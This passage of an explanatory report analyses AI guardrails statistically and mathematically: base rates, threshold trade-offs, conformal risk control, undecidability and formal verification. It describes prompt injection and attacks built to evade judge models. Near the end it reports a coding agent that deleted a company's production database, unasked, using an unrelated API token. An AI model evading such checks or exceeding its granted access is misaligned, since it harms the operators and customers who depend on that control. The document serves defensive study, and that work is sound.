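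Collusion defeats controls that rely on two people checking each other. If the employee who proposes exemptions from the advice rule colludes with the one who approves them, they can exempt the sales team's chatbot. Outsiders can also be involved. For example, a customer could get the judge model's exact instructions from an employee and word requests to get past it.

The last limitation is that outside events may change a guardrail's error rates even though its code stays the same. For example, the supplier may replace the model behind the chatbot, or a market crash may triple the number of questions about investments.

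None of these six quite describes the ordinary mistakes of a classifier, which can misjudge a sentence even when everyone has done their job and nothing outside has changed. COSO's more general point, that no system of internal control will always do what its designers intended, does cover them. Such mistakes are probably the limitation that matters most from day to day for guardrails that use a model to interpret language.

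COSO considers internal control effective if it reduces the risk of missing an objective to "an acceptable level", so an effective system can still leave some risk, called residual risk. Somebody has to estimate that risk and decide whether to accept it, and EU law has its own requirements on this for some AI systems. The estimate needs both the number of remaining violations and the harm they do, because fifty answers that slightly overstate a fund's past returns may matter less than one that persuades a pensioner to move her savings. It should also include harms the policy doesn't cover, such as the ruinous loan.

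### What a 95% detection rate means in a million conversations

Suppose the bank's chatbot has a million conversations a year and, without a guardrail, 1 in 1,000 would break the policy. The guardrail catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

There are then 1,000 violations, of which the guardrail catches 950 and misses 50. The other 999,000 conversations produce 9,990 false alarms. In total the guardrail raises 10,940 flags, and 950 of them are right, which is 8.7%. The general formula is:

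share of flags that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of all conversations that violate the policy. The share of correct flags is low because violations are rare, so false alarms on 1% of the compliant conversations outnumber correct flags on 95% of the violations. If 1 in 10 conversations broke the policy, 91% of the same guardrail's flags would be correct.

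For this reason, a guardrail can do well on a benchmark and still raise mostly false alarms in use. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) asked several language models to judge whether an agent's proposed action fitted its assigned task. On the Chinese version of the test, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.0% of the attacks and 3.2% of the harmless actions. When half of all actions are attacks, 96.7% of the actions it blocks are attacks. Ge calculates that this share falls to 22.7% when 1 in 100 actions is an attack. At the bank's base rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would be 2.8%.

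The bank's guardrail still prevents 950 violations, a worthwhile reduction if violations do real harm. But if the bank blocks every flagged answer, it wrongly refuses 9,990 customers. If employees review the flags instead, they see about 30 a day, more than nine in ten of them harmless, and may get into the habit of approving whatever appears.

### Why the block rate is not an error rate

The bank's dashboard would show that the guardrail blocked 1.09% of conversations. Suppose a supplier's update then halves the number of violations the guardrail catches, from 950 to 475, without changing the false alarms. The block rate would fall to 1.05%, which few people would notice, but missed violations would rise from 50 to 525. A rise in the block rate would also be ambiguous, since it could mean more violations, better detection or more false alarms.

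Pal and colleagues make the same distinction. Uber monitors how often its guardrails allow and block messages, but uses those rates only to find examples worth investigating. To measure errors, it needs examples whose correct answer is known or that people have judged independently. A stronger model labels a sample of real conversations without seeing the guardrail's decisions. People then check the cases where the label and the guardrail's decision differ, and a sample of those where they match, because both models can make the same mistake. Uber reports that its guardrails wrongly block less than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allow less than 2% of those they should stop.

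Missed violations are much harder to measure than false alarms. In the bank's example, 989,060 conversations pass the guardrail, and only 50 of them are violations. An employee who read 1,000 of these conversations at random would have about a 5% chance of finding a violation. The bank can improve the odds by sampling conversations where violations are likely, such as those that mention funds or retirement, but it will then miss violations in conversations that don't fit the pattern.

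### Moving the threshold

*Gate AI* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. It is a vendor's test of its own guardrail against attacks on language models, so its figures may overstate the product's performance. At a setting that limited false alarms to 1%, the guardrail caught 95.4% of attacks. At a stricter setting, it caught 98.9%, but false alarms rose to 4.2%.

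Cognetti and Krishnamachari report a similar trade-off for Jev. When they blocked prompts that scored at least 0.765, the model behind the filter answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts, and the system refused 4.0% of the safe ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.51 reduced the share of harmful prompts answered to 2.4% but raised the share of safe prompts refused to 10.0%. The table applies each pair of rates to the bank's million conversations.

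| Setting | Violations missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's guardrail | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| *Gate AI*, few false alarms | 46 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| *Gate AI*, stricter | 11 | 41,958 | 2.3% |
| Cognetti and Krishnamachari, threshold 0.765 | 46 | 39,960 | 2.3% |
| Cognetti and Krishnamachari, threshold 0.51 | 24 | 99,900 | 1.0% |

At the vendor's rates, the stricter setting would catch 35 more violations and raise 31,968 more false alarms, or about 900 for each extra violation caught. The bank should prefer the stricter setting only if a missed violation is worse than about 900 needless refusals. A missed violation may be that bad if it gives instructions for a weapon, but probably not if it is a vague remark about index funds.

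A bank can't treat the figures for Jev as a forecast either. The safe prompts came from a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous, such as how best to choke an opponent in judo. Ordinary customers rarely ask such questions. The harmful-prompt figure counts every reply that wasn't a refusal, including some harmless ones.

Some guardrails offer no useful threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guardrail that reasons in words before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful content. With such a model, a bank may have to change the instructions instead of the threshold. That involves trade-offs too. In Uber's tests, adding a list of forbidden requests to a list of permitted ones cut wrongly allowed messages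 from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised wrongly blocked ones from 3.6% to 8.2%.

Error rates also depend heavily on the test. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, models' reasoning and final answers, and found that Google's ShieldGemma models raised false alarms much more often than they missed unsafe content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found the reverse for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which wrongly flagged 3.8% of safe items and missed 50.2% of unsafe ones. The two benchmarks used different material and may have used different settings, but a bank that read only one of them could expect the wrong kind of problem. Even the best-balanced model for final answers in *TRACE* missed 10.60% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.76% of safe ones.

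### What a clean test can support

Companies often test a guardrail, find no failures and treat this as proof. A simple calculation shows how much it proves. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

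The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 3,000 conversations without a violation, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 violations in a million uses. In the bank's example, this is the violation rate with no guardrail. If the bank switched its guardrail off and ran 3,000 random conversations, it would see no violations about one time in twenty.

To support a claim of at most 50 violations in a million conversations, the bank would need to test 60,000 conversations and find no violations. But a guardrail that just met that limit would let through three violations on average in a test of that size, so it would usually fail. The bank could allow for a few violations, but the test would then have to be longer.

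Testing the guardrail on messages already known to be violations takes less work. Ge gave GPT-4o-mini 100 attacks from an outside benchmark, and it detected all of them. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 96.4% to 100%, so it could still miss up to 3.6% of such attacks. (The 3/n rule gives 3.0% because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.) If the same interval applied to the bank's 1,000 violations, the guardrail could miss up to 36 of them.

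That holds only if the tests resemble the violations that will occur. Ge also wrote 30 attacks designed to evade a judge, using double negatives, disguised tasks and false claims of authority. GPT-4o-mini caught half of them. The tests must also be independent. If a bank writes 30 forbidden questions and has a model reword each one 100 times, it has 3,000 tests, but they may provide little more evidence than the original 30.

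Attack tests are also limited to the attacks that testers choose to try. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that such testing shows "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". They tried to prove something stronger about three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text. A classifier converts each text into a long list of numbers before it decides, so they took the numbers for 10,000 harmful texts, drew boxes around them and calculated whether the classifier was guaranteed to flag every point inside.

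All three classifiers failed for every set of boxes. This doesn't prove that people can write texts that exploit the gaps, because some points inside a box may not correspond to any real text, and the method can't convert a point back into words. Even a classifier that passed could miss harmful texts unlike the 10,000 examples, because those texts could fall outside the boxes.

### A real statistical assurance and when it lapses

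Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps an error rate below a target with a stated confidence. It needs no assumption about how the model works or why it makes mistakes. Kotte (2026) used it in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* to decide when a model should give or withhold an answer.

A bank could apply it as follows. Staff label a random sample of the chatbot's draft answers as compliant or not, and the guardrail gives each one a score for how safe it appears. For each possible threshold, the bank looks at the n answers that would pass and finds the share that break the policy. It then adds a margin, because the sample may have been lucky. In the simplest version, the upper bound is:

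observed violation rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the sample misleads the bank. With 1,000 passing answers and a δ of 10%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so an observed rate of 5% gives a bound of 8.9%. The bank starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones, and stops when the bound exceeds its target. It then uses the last threshold whose bound met the target.

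This margin is far too wide for a target of 1 violation in 10,000 answers. Other formulas give tighter margins, but the 3/n rule still applies, so at 95% confidence the bank would need about 30,000 labelled answers with no violations. Kotte also shows that a model may have to withhold many answers to meet a strict target. If 24% of its answers are wrong and the target is 10%, it must withhold at least 15.6% of all its answers, even if it can pick out the wrong ones perfectly.

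*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies related statistics to guardrails. Many hosted models return only a verdict, with no score to set a threshold on, so the method chooses among sets of instructions for a judge model. It accepts a set only if the 90% confidence upper bound on its miss rate is below the target. It also corrects for the number of sets tested, because testing more of them makes it more likely that a poor one will pass by luck.

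They tested prompt injection, in which outside text carries hidden instructions for a model. Whenever the procedure accepted a set of instructions, the miss rate on fresh test data stayed at or below the target. Stricter targets again meant more false alarms. On one dataset, GPT-5.4-mini let through 89% of harmless inputs with a maximum miss rate of 30%, and 78% with a maximum of 10%. This is a real statistical assurance, but it is far from a guarantee, because even the 10% target would allow 100 misses among the bank's 1,000 violations.

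The assurance also depends on later messages resembling the labelled examples, because the calculation treats both as random draws from the same source. If the bank adds a pension product, opens the chatbot to business customers or switches to a newer judge model, that assumption fails and the bound no longer applies, but the software gives no warning. Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another where the model's basic error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the resulting error rate exceeded the target.

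Attackers cause a similar problem, because they can keep trying until something works. Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts at each attack. With instructions chosen for the 10% target, no more than 7% of the attacks got through. But they present this result only as a check on robustness, because the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

A bound on the overall error rate can also hide a serious problem in one part of the work. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends emails. Outside text may reasonably influence the body of a message, but it should not determine the recipient or a payment account. If payments make up 1% of an agent's actions, every payment could be wrong while the overall error rate stayed at 1%. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for each kind of field. If conditions change and the thresholds stay fixed, the paper reports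 only the observed results and no longer claims a guarantee.

A bank can restore the assurance by labelling a fresh sample and recalculating the threshold. It has to budget for repeated labelling and decide which changes in its products, customers or models should trigger relabelling.

### When two checks miss the same violations

A second check can catch what the first one missed. If either check can block a message, a violation gets through only when both fail:

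P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of violations. Their combined miss rate is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, only if they are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss a violation because the first missed it. At that rate, they would miss 2.5 of the bank's 1,000 violations on average. If the second check instead misses half of the violations that got past the first, the combined rate is 2.5%, or 25 violations.

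Ge's results make it possible to calculate this for two real judge models. On the Chinese test, Qwen3.5-9B missed 3.5% of the attacks and GPT-4o-mini missed 7.0%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.25%. Ge also reports that both models blocked 91.9% of the attacks, so at least one of them missed the remaining 8.1%. Adding the separate miss rates counts the shared misses twice, and subtracting 8.1% leaves the share that both missed:

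3.5% + 7.0% − 8.1% = 2.4%

GPT-4o-mini missed 7.0% of all attacks, but more than two-thirds of those that Qwen3.5-9B had already missed. That is about ten times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies was not enough to prevent this overlap. Both models worked from the same instructions, and some attacks were probably hard for any model to recognise.

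The extra protection also brings more false alarms. Qwen3.5-9B blocked 34.1% of harmless actions and GPT-4o-mini blocked 3.2%. Letting either model block an action would block 35.4% of harmless actions. Ge therefore blocked an action only when both models flagged it. This reduced false alarms to 1.9% but missed 8.1% of attacks, more than either model missed alone.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried adding a second check. Jev first scored the prompt and, in uncertain cases, then scored the model's answer. The second check blocked seven of the 36 answers it reviewed to prompts labelled harmful, and six of the 43 it reviewed to safe prompts. Some of the 29 answers it passed in the harmful group may have been harmless, so that figure is not a reliable count of missed violations. The second check received only the cases that the first had left uncertain, so a supplier's headline detection rate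 would have been a poor guide to what it added.

To find out what a second check adds, a bank should test it on violations that the first check missed. This also applies when the second check is a human reviewer, because that person may find the same answers hard to judge.

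## Which rules a guardrail can enforce without error

The error rates given so far come mostly from guardrails that interpret language. With better models and more labelled examples, suppliers could eliminate errors for some rules, but other rules make some errors unavoidable however well the software is engineered.

### Decidable and undecidable rules

A rule is decidable if there is a procedure that always finishes and correctly determines whether any given text breaks the rule. The procedure may be slow.

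The rule "Never output a 16-digit number" is decidable. Software can read the text from left to right and count consecutive digits, resetting to zero at any other character. Because the text is finite, the check always finishes. The same is true of any list of banned phrases, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, and even of some rules that depend on context, such as a ban on one word unless a particular other word follows it.

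The rule "Never output a program that will delete files" is undecidable, although it looks just as definite. Software could run the program in isolation and detect a deletion if one occurs. But if the program has run for an hour without deleting anything, it might still delete a file later or never do so, and the software cannot determine how long to wait.

A guardrail that reads a program's code still cannot always tell whether the program would delete a file. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect detector of file-deleting programs existed. To find out whether any program P stops, someone could write a new program that simulates P without touching any real files, and then deletes one. The new program would delete a file only if P stops, so the detector's result would show whether P stops. That would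 contradict Turing's proof, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

The rule "never output a false statement" is also undecidable, because it covers arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no machine can list all the true statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers without including false ones. If a procedure could sort every such statement into true or false, a machine could make that list by checking the statements one by one and keeping the true ones. Narrower rules about truth can be decidable. Software can check statements about a fund's annual fee or a bank's charges by looking them up, and a procedure exists for deciding any statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication.

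### The theorem and its proof

Amer and colleagues apply these ideas to guardrails. In their model, a chatbot takes a prompt, makes some random choices and produces a text. They assume that the right prompt can make it produce any finite text. A policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts, and an exact guardrail blocks all of them and passes everything else. A guardrail can easily avoid missed violations by blocking everything, or avoid false alarms by passing everything, but an exact guardrail must avoid both.

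Under these assumptions, they prove two things:

- An exact guardrail exists if and only if the rule is decidable.
- If the rule is undecidable, every guardrail gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. A guardrail with no missed violations blocks infinitely many permitted texts, and one with no false alarms passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

One direction of the first claim is immediate. If a rule is decidable, the company can use the decision procedure as its guardrail.

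For the other direction, suppose a rule has an exact guardrail, and someone wants to know whether a particular text breaks the rule. The guardrail checks a text together with the prompt that led to it, so they first need such a prompt. They can find one by trying all combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces the text. The search must end because the model can produce any text. They then submit the prompt and the text to the guardrail, which classifies the text correctly because it is exact. This procedure works for every text and always finishes, so the rule is decidable. An undecidable rule therefore has no exact guardrail.

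The second claim follows from the first. Suppose a guardrail for an undecidable rule made only a million mistakes. If the software first checked a list of those million texts with the correct verdicts, it would make no mistakes, which is impossible. Nobody has to know what is on the list, because the contradiction only requires that the list exist. The same argument works for any finite number of mistakes, so the guardrail must make infinitely many. If it never misses a violation, they are all false alarms.

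This limit applies to every kind of guardrail, including word lists and judge models. Making random choices doesn't remove it, because for any undecidable rule, a guardrail that uses them is wrong at least half the time on at least one text. A developer also can't avoid the limit by building a model that never breaks the rule, at least when the rule is to make only true statements about arithmetic. Such a model would be unable to produce infinitely many other true statements. Amer and colleagues also show that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no general procedure can determine from a guardrail's code whether it misses any of them, although people can still prove the answer for particular guardrails.

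Most of this argument is old. Earlier researchers used similar reasoning to show that no procedure can recognise every computer virus, and others have since applied it to filtering language models.

### How much of this applies to a real chatbot

Real chatbots have a maximum answer length, so they can give only a finite number of different answers. In principle, a guardrail could check each answer against a complete list of the forbidden ones. An exact guardrail therefore exists for every length limit, even if the rule is undecidable without one.

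The list would be too long to store, since 100 possible characters give 10²⁰⁰⁰ different texts of exactly 1,000 characters. A cleverer method might exist for a given length limit, but no general method can take any limit and produce the exact guardrail for an undecidable rule. Such a method would make the rule decidable, because anyone could check a text by measuring its length, generating the guardrail for that length and running it. A particular chatbot might still have an exact guardrail that takes little computation to run, but engineers have no general method for finding it.

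The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, because infinitely many mistakes can still be rare. Infinitely many whole numbers are multiples of a billion, but none of those from one to a thousand are. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any target above zero, some guardrail misses no violations and has a false-alarm rate below the target. To build one, a company would take enough of the chatbot's likely outputs to cover, say, 99.9% of its use, allow the permitted ones and block everything else. This is practical for a chatbot that picks from 400 standard replies, because the compliance department can read them all, but not for one that composes its own sentences and seldom repeats itself.

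Many company rules are too vague for the theorem to apply. It covers rules that pick out a definite set of texts, and "do not give personal investment advice" doesn't yet do that. Once the bank defines the rule precisely, it may be decidable. For example, the bank could forbid any answer containing both the word "recommend" and the name of one of its funds. A guardrail can enforce that rule exactly, but the chatbot can still advise customers in other words. Similarly, an exact ban on 16-digit numbers blocks some harmless order numbers and lets through American Express card numbers, which have 15 digits.

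Rules about a text's effect on its reader need similar care. Amer and colleagues prove that a ban on messages that lead the reader to a harmful action is undecidable, but only for an imaginary reader who can receive any program as instructions and carry it out perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. No customer can do this, and Amer and colleagues state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

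For a company, the theorem has a narrower use than its title suggests. It shows that a supplier is wrong to claim that its product, or any future version of it, will enforce without error every rule a customer might write. A supplier that promises exact enforcement of one particular rule may be right, and the bank should ask for the exact wording and the range of texts it covers. The theorem doesn't explain why a judge model would pass the remark about the aunt's property fund, and it can't be used to predict how many such remarks will get through next year. Today's guardrails make so many ordinary mistakes that the mathematical limit is probably seldom what holds them back.

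Restricting which programs an agent may write can turn an undecidable problem into a decidable one. If a company allows only programs whose maximum running time can be calculated automatically from the code, software can run each program in isolation for that long and check whether it deletes anything.

### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

Companies can also enforce the ban on deleting files with software that checks a program's actions as it runs and stops it when it is about to delete a file. Amer and colleagues call this kind of guardrail a monitor. It doesn't need to predict what the program will do, because it only compares the next action with a list of forbidden ones. It prevents every deletion and never stops a program that hasn't tried to delete anything. No guardrail that reads programs in advance can enforce the ban without error.

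A guardrail can enforce a ban without error only if somebody has named the forbidden actions, the guardrail can detect every action the program takes, and it can stop each one before it has any effect. The second condition fails if, for example, the program deletes data through another system that the guardrail cannot monitor.

The 500-euro limit on the agent that pays suppliers is a monitor of this type. It produces no false positives or false negatives when measured against its own rule.

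However, the agent could make thirteen payments of 480 euros, a total of 6,240, without breaking the limit on single payments. A monitor can deal with this because it can take account of everything the program has done so far. Suppose the company adds a daily limit of 2,000 euros. The software adds each request to the day's earlier payments, so it allows four payments of 480 euros (1,920 in total) and refuses a fifth. The daily limit is as exact as the limit on single payments, but it does not stop payments spread over several weeks. Somebody would have to think of that case and add another rule.

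The company can also choose the wrong amount. If most of its genuine invoices are for 600 to 900 euros, a limit of 500 euros blocks nearly all of them, and an employee has to release each one by hand. A limit of 50,000 euros would hardly ever block a payment. No limit on amounts can establish whether the company owes the money, so a payment of 480 euros to a fraudster would pass the 500-euro limit.

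Monitoring helps much less when the harm lies in what an agent writes. Suppose the agent emails the finance department and asks it to pay a false invoice for 5,000 euros. A monitor could enforce a ban on all emails exactly, but to stop only the misleading ones, it would have to judge their content before sending them. Amer and colleagues prove that if a rule about texts is undecidable, no monitor can exactly enforce a ban on delivering the texts it forbids. The company would do better to apply a limit to the finance department's payments as well, because the transfer that follows the email is a definite action that software can refuse.

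### Tolerated error rates in place of "never"

A low average error rate can hide large losses if attackers cause the errors. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guardrail, and λ is the minimum loss from such an output.

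Suppose the supplier agent handles 100,000 invoices a year, 1 in 1,000 is a forgery, and the guardrail misses 5% of the forgeries. On average, five forgeries then get through each year. If each one costs at least 20,000 euros, the expected loss is at least 100,000 euros a year, or 1 euro per invoice. A report on the agent could still truthfully give its success rate against forgery as 99.995% of all invoices.

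The bound is arithmetic from assumed figures. It doesn't depend on the theorem, and it also holds for decidable rules. A company can use it to see which quantities to try to reduce. A better classifier lowers σ, and the 500-euro limit lowers λ. With that limit, the same five forgeries cost at most 2,500 euros a year if each leads to a single payment.

Amer and colleagues recommend that policies stop using the word "never" for outputs that a rule identifies by their meaning or effect. The policy should instead state a tolerated error rate, the assumed pattern of use and kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. The bank might rewrite its advice rule like this: "In conversations like last quarter's, at most 1 answer in 10,000 recommends a product. When testers make 100 attempts each, at most 5% of attempts produce a recommendation. The compliance department reviews every known case."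 The bank would need a statistical assurance to support the first figure. The bank could still use "never" for transfers above the limit.

A bank that writes "never" into its rule will still have violations, but no agreed point at which somebody must act. A tolerated rate sets that point, though some managers will object that it looks like permission to break the rule, and staff may indeed come to treat 1 in 10,000 as a quota. The rewritten rule also requires the bank to state openly how it balances missed violations against false alarms, including any harm from blocking too much. The theorem doesn't determine that balance, so the people who write the policy have to choose it.

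### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that testing an AI system and tolerating a certain error rate is not enough when the system could do serious damage. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that above some level of risk, developers should have to show a quantitative guarantee of safety. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

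The programme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In the version closest to a guardrail, the verifier must approve every output before it reaches the world.

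This is consistent with the theorem, because the verifier can reject whatever it cannot prove safe. It then misses no violations but may also reject permitted outputs. The theorem implies that, for an undecidable rule, it must reject infinitely many of them. Whether this matters depends on how often users need those outputs.

The supplier agent would suit this approach well. The specification could be that no sequence of requests moves more than 2,000 euros in a day, and the world model would need to cover little more than the payment software. The approach is much harder to apply to a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of one that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, which for the bank would include a customer's debts and next year's share prices. The developers could instead forbid advice that the model "believes"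 to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a model whose workings they don't understand. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a specification written in ordinary language, as when the bank gives its policy to a judge model. Hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as a payment limit, are at level 3. A level 7 specification would capture everything that people might want in every context.

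Even a flawless proof is only as good as the world model behind it. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model's error per step (ε) is 1 in 1,000, a proof about 1,000 steps gives only 37% assurance, compared with 99.9% if ε is 1 in a million. Proofs about long sequences of actions therefore need extremely accurate models.

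Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for most of what matters. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of symbolic rules needed for proofs, and that even with such rules, nobody could gather accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

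Stating the assumptions is an advantage, but it doesn't make a model of customers' finances more accurate. For the bank's advice rule, the critics have the stronger case at present. The programme is more convincing for narrow tasks that need only a small world model. Its proposals include computers that provably block logins without the right credentials, and DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

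### Machine-checked proofs and their specifications

The approach has advanced furthest in ordinary software, where engineers call it formal verification. They state a property of a program mathematically and prove that it holds for every input the statement covers. Until recently this took experts years, so few companies attempted it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A fuzz test feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash, and the proofs cover 239 entry points for such tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, for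 inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Clean fuzz tests alone would have shown only that failures were probably rare.

The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of one type of computer, a RISC-V machine running Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) extends such work to x86 processors, which are far more common, with a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program. The proof is about the finished machine code, so it holds even if the compiler that produced the code has bugs.

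Turing's result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people or AI systems can still find a proof for a particular program, or rewrite the program if they can't. It matters little whether a language model wrote the proof, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker will reject any invalid proof, and the model then has to try again.

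A proof checker cannot determine whether the proved property was the one people needed. For example, a proof could show that a calculator never crashes, even if it displays 7 whatever the user types. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, acknowledge this limit of their own product in *The proof is in the spec*. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the assumptions.

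The compression program lean-zip is a good test of how far a proof can be relied on. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct without human help, according to kirancodes.me. A tester then ran it 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code, according to results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The tester did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run.

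The bank could use formal verification to prove that its payment software refuses every transfer above 500 euros. It could also prove that no answer reaches a customer without passing through the guardrail, so that if credentials expired, the system would hold answers back instead of releasing them unchecked. But to prove that the guardrail recognises investment advice, the bank would first need a definition of advice as precise as "above 500 euros", and its compliance officers would have to agree on it.

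## Why passing the checks does not make a system safe

Even if the bank's compliance officers agreed on a definition of investment advice and the guardrail enforced it without error, the chatbot could still harm customers while complying with that one rule.

A system is safe if using it is unlikely to cause anyone serious harm. Safety therefore depends on who relies on the system, what they use it for, and what actions it can take. For example, the chatbot might tell someone that money in a notice account is available at once, when withdrawals take 90 days. A bank employee would probably spot the mistake, but a customer who has to pay a house deposit on Friday may lose the house. A check that covers only the wording of the answer cannot distinguish the two cases, because the wording is the same in both.

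An agent that misread the same terms could cause harm even if nobody relied on what it said, for example by closing the account and triggering a penalty. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne, who warns that a mistake can have much wider effects once an agent has access to data, tools and outside systems.

### The argument and its premises

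The argument that a clean check does not prove safety has two premises:

- A guardrail checks only for the things its rules or training cover.
- Harm can also come from things nobody listed, from permitted steps in combination, or from facts the check cannot see.

If both are true, a system can pass every check and still cause harm.

The first premise is obvious for word lists and permission rules, but less so for a judge model, which a company could tell to block anything harmful. Such a broad instruction extends what the check can catch, but the check still misses any harm that the model doesn't recognise from the text it receives. Suppose a coding agent rewrites a company's invoicing software so that it rounds up every line instead of the total, and thousands of customers pay a few cents too much each month. The code looks ordinary, and a judge would have to work through some invoices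 to notice the problem.

Permitted steps that are acceptable alone can also cause harm together. A bank might let an agent read complaint files, save summaries to a shared folder, and send links to that folder to an outside law firm. These steps could send the firm details of customers it doesn't represent. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about automated incident response, told TechTarget that an agent can also make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. Somebody has to think of such a sequence before a monitor can stop it, as with the 480-euro payments that stayed under the supplier agent's limit.

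The best measurements of how missing context affects safety checks come from health advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model scored the safety of each response from the recent conversation alone. For 5,657 of the conversations, it scored the responses again with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats, such as chronic illnesses and medication. About one in four conversations first rated low-risk were rated high-risk when the judge had the profile.

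Conversations about fitness and lifestyle changed most. They had looked among the safest, but their high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the country. Advice to lift heavy weights is fine for most healthy adults but may be dangerous for someone who has recently had surgery, and the advice itself does not show which of them is reading it.

These scores are a language model's judgments of risk, not counts of injuries, and a model that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may be quicker to see danger. The conversations with a usable profile were also riskier than average from the start. However, *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a similar gap between the scores of judges that knew about the user and judges that didn't, especially for vulnerable users. Adding details that people might realistically include in their questions narrowed the gap only slightly. A company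 could give its guardrail the user's history, but storing and processing more medical information would create a privacy risk.

The argument shows that passing the checks isn't proof of safety, but passing may still be evidence of it. The argument's second premise is also weaker for narrow systems. A chatbot that can only choose among 400 approved replies, and cannot act on anything, has few ways to cause serious harm, far fewer than an agent with access to a company's servers.

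### How a coding agent deleted a company's database

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

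The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, which developers use to test software away from real customers, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage hosted by the cloud provider Railway. It used an API token, a string of characters that authorises software to act on an account, from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know that it could also be used to delete volumes.

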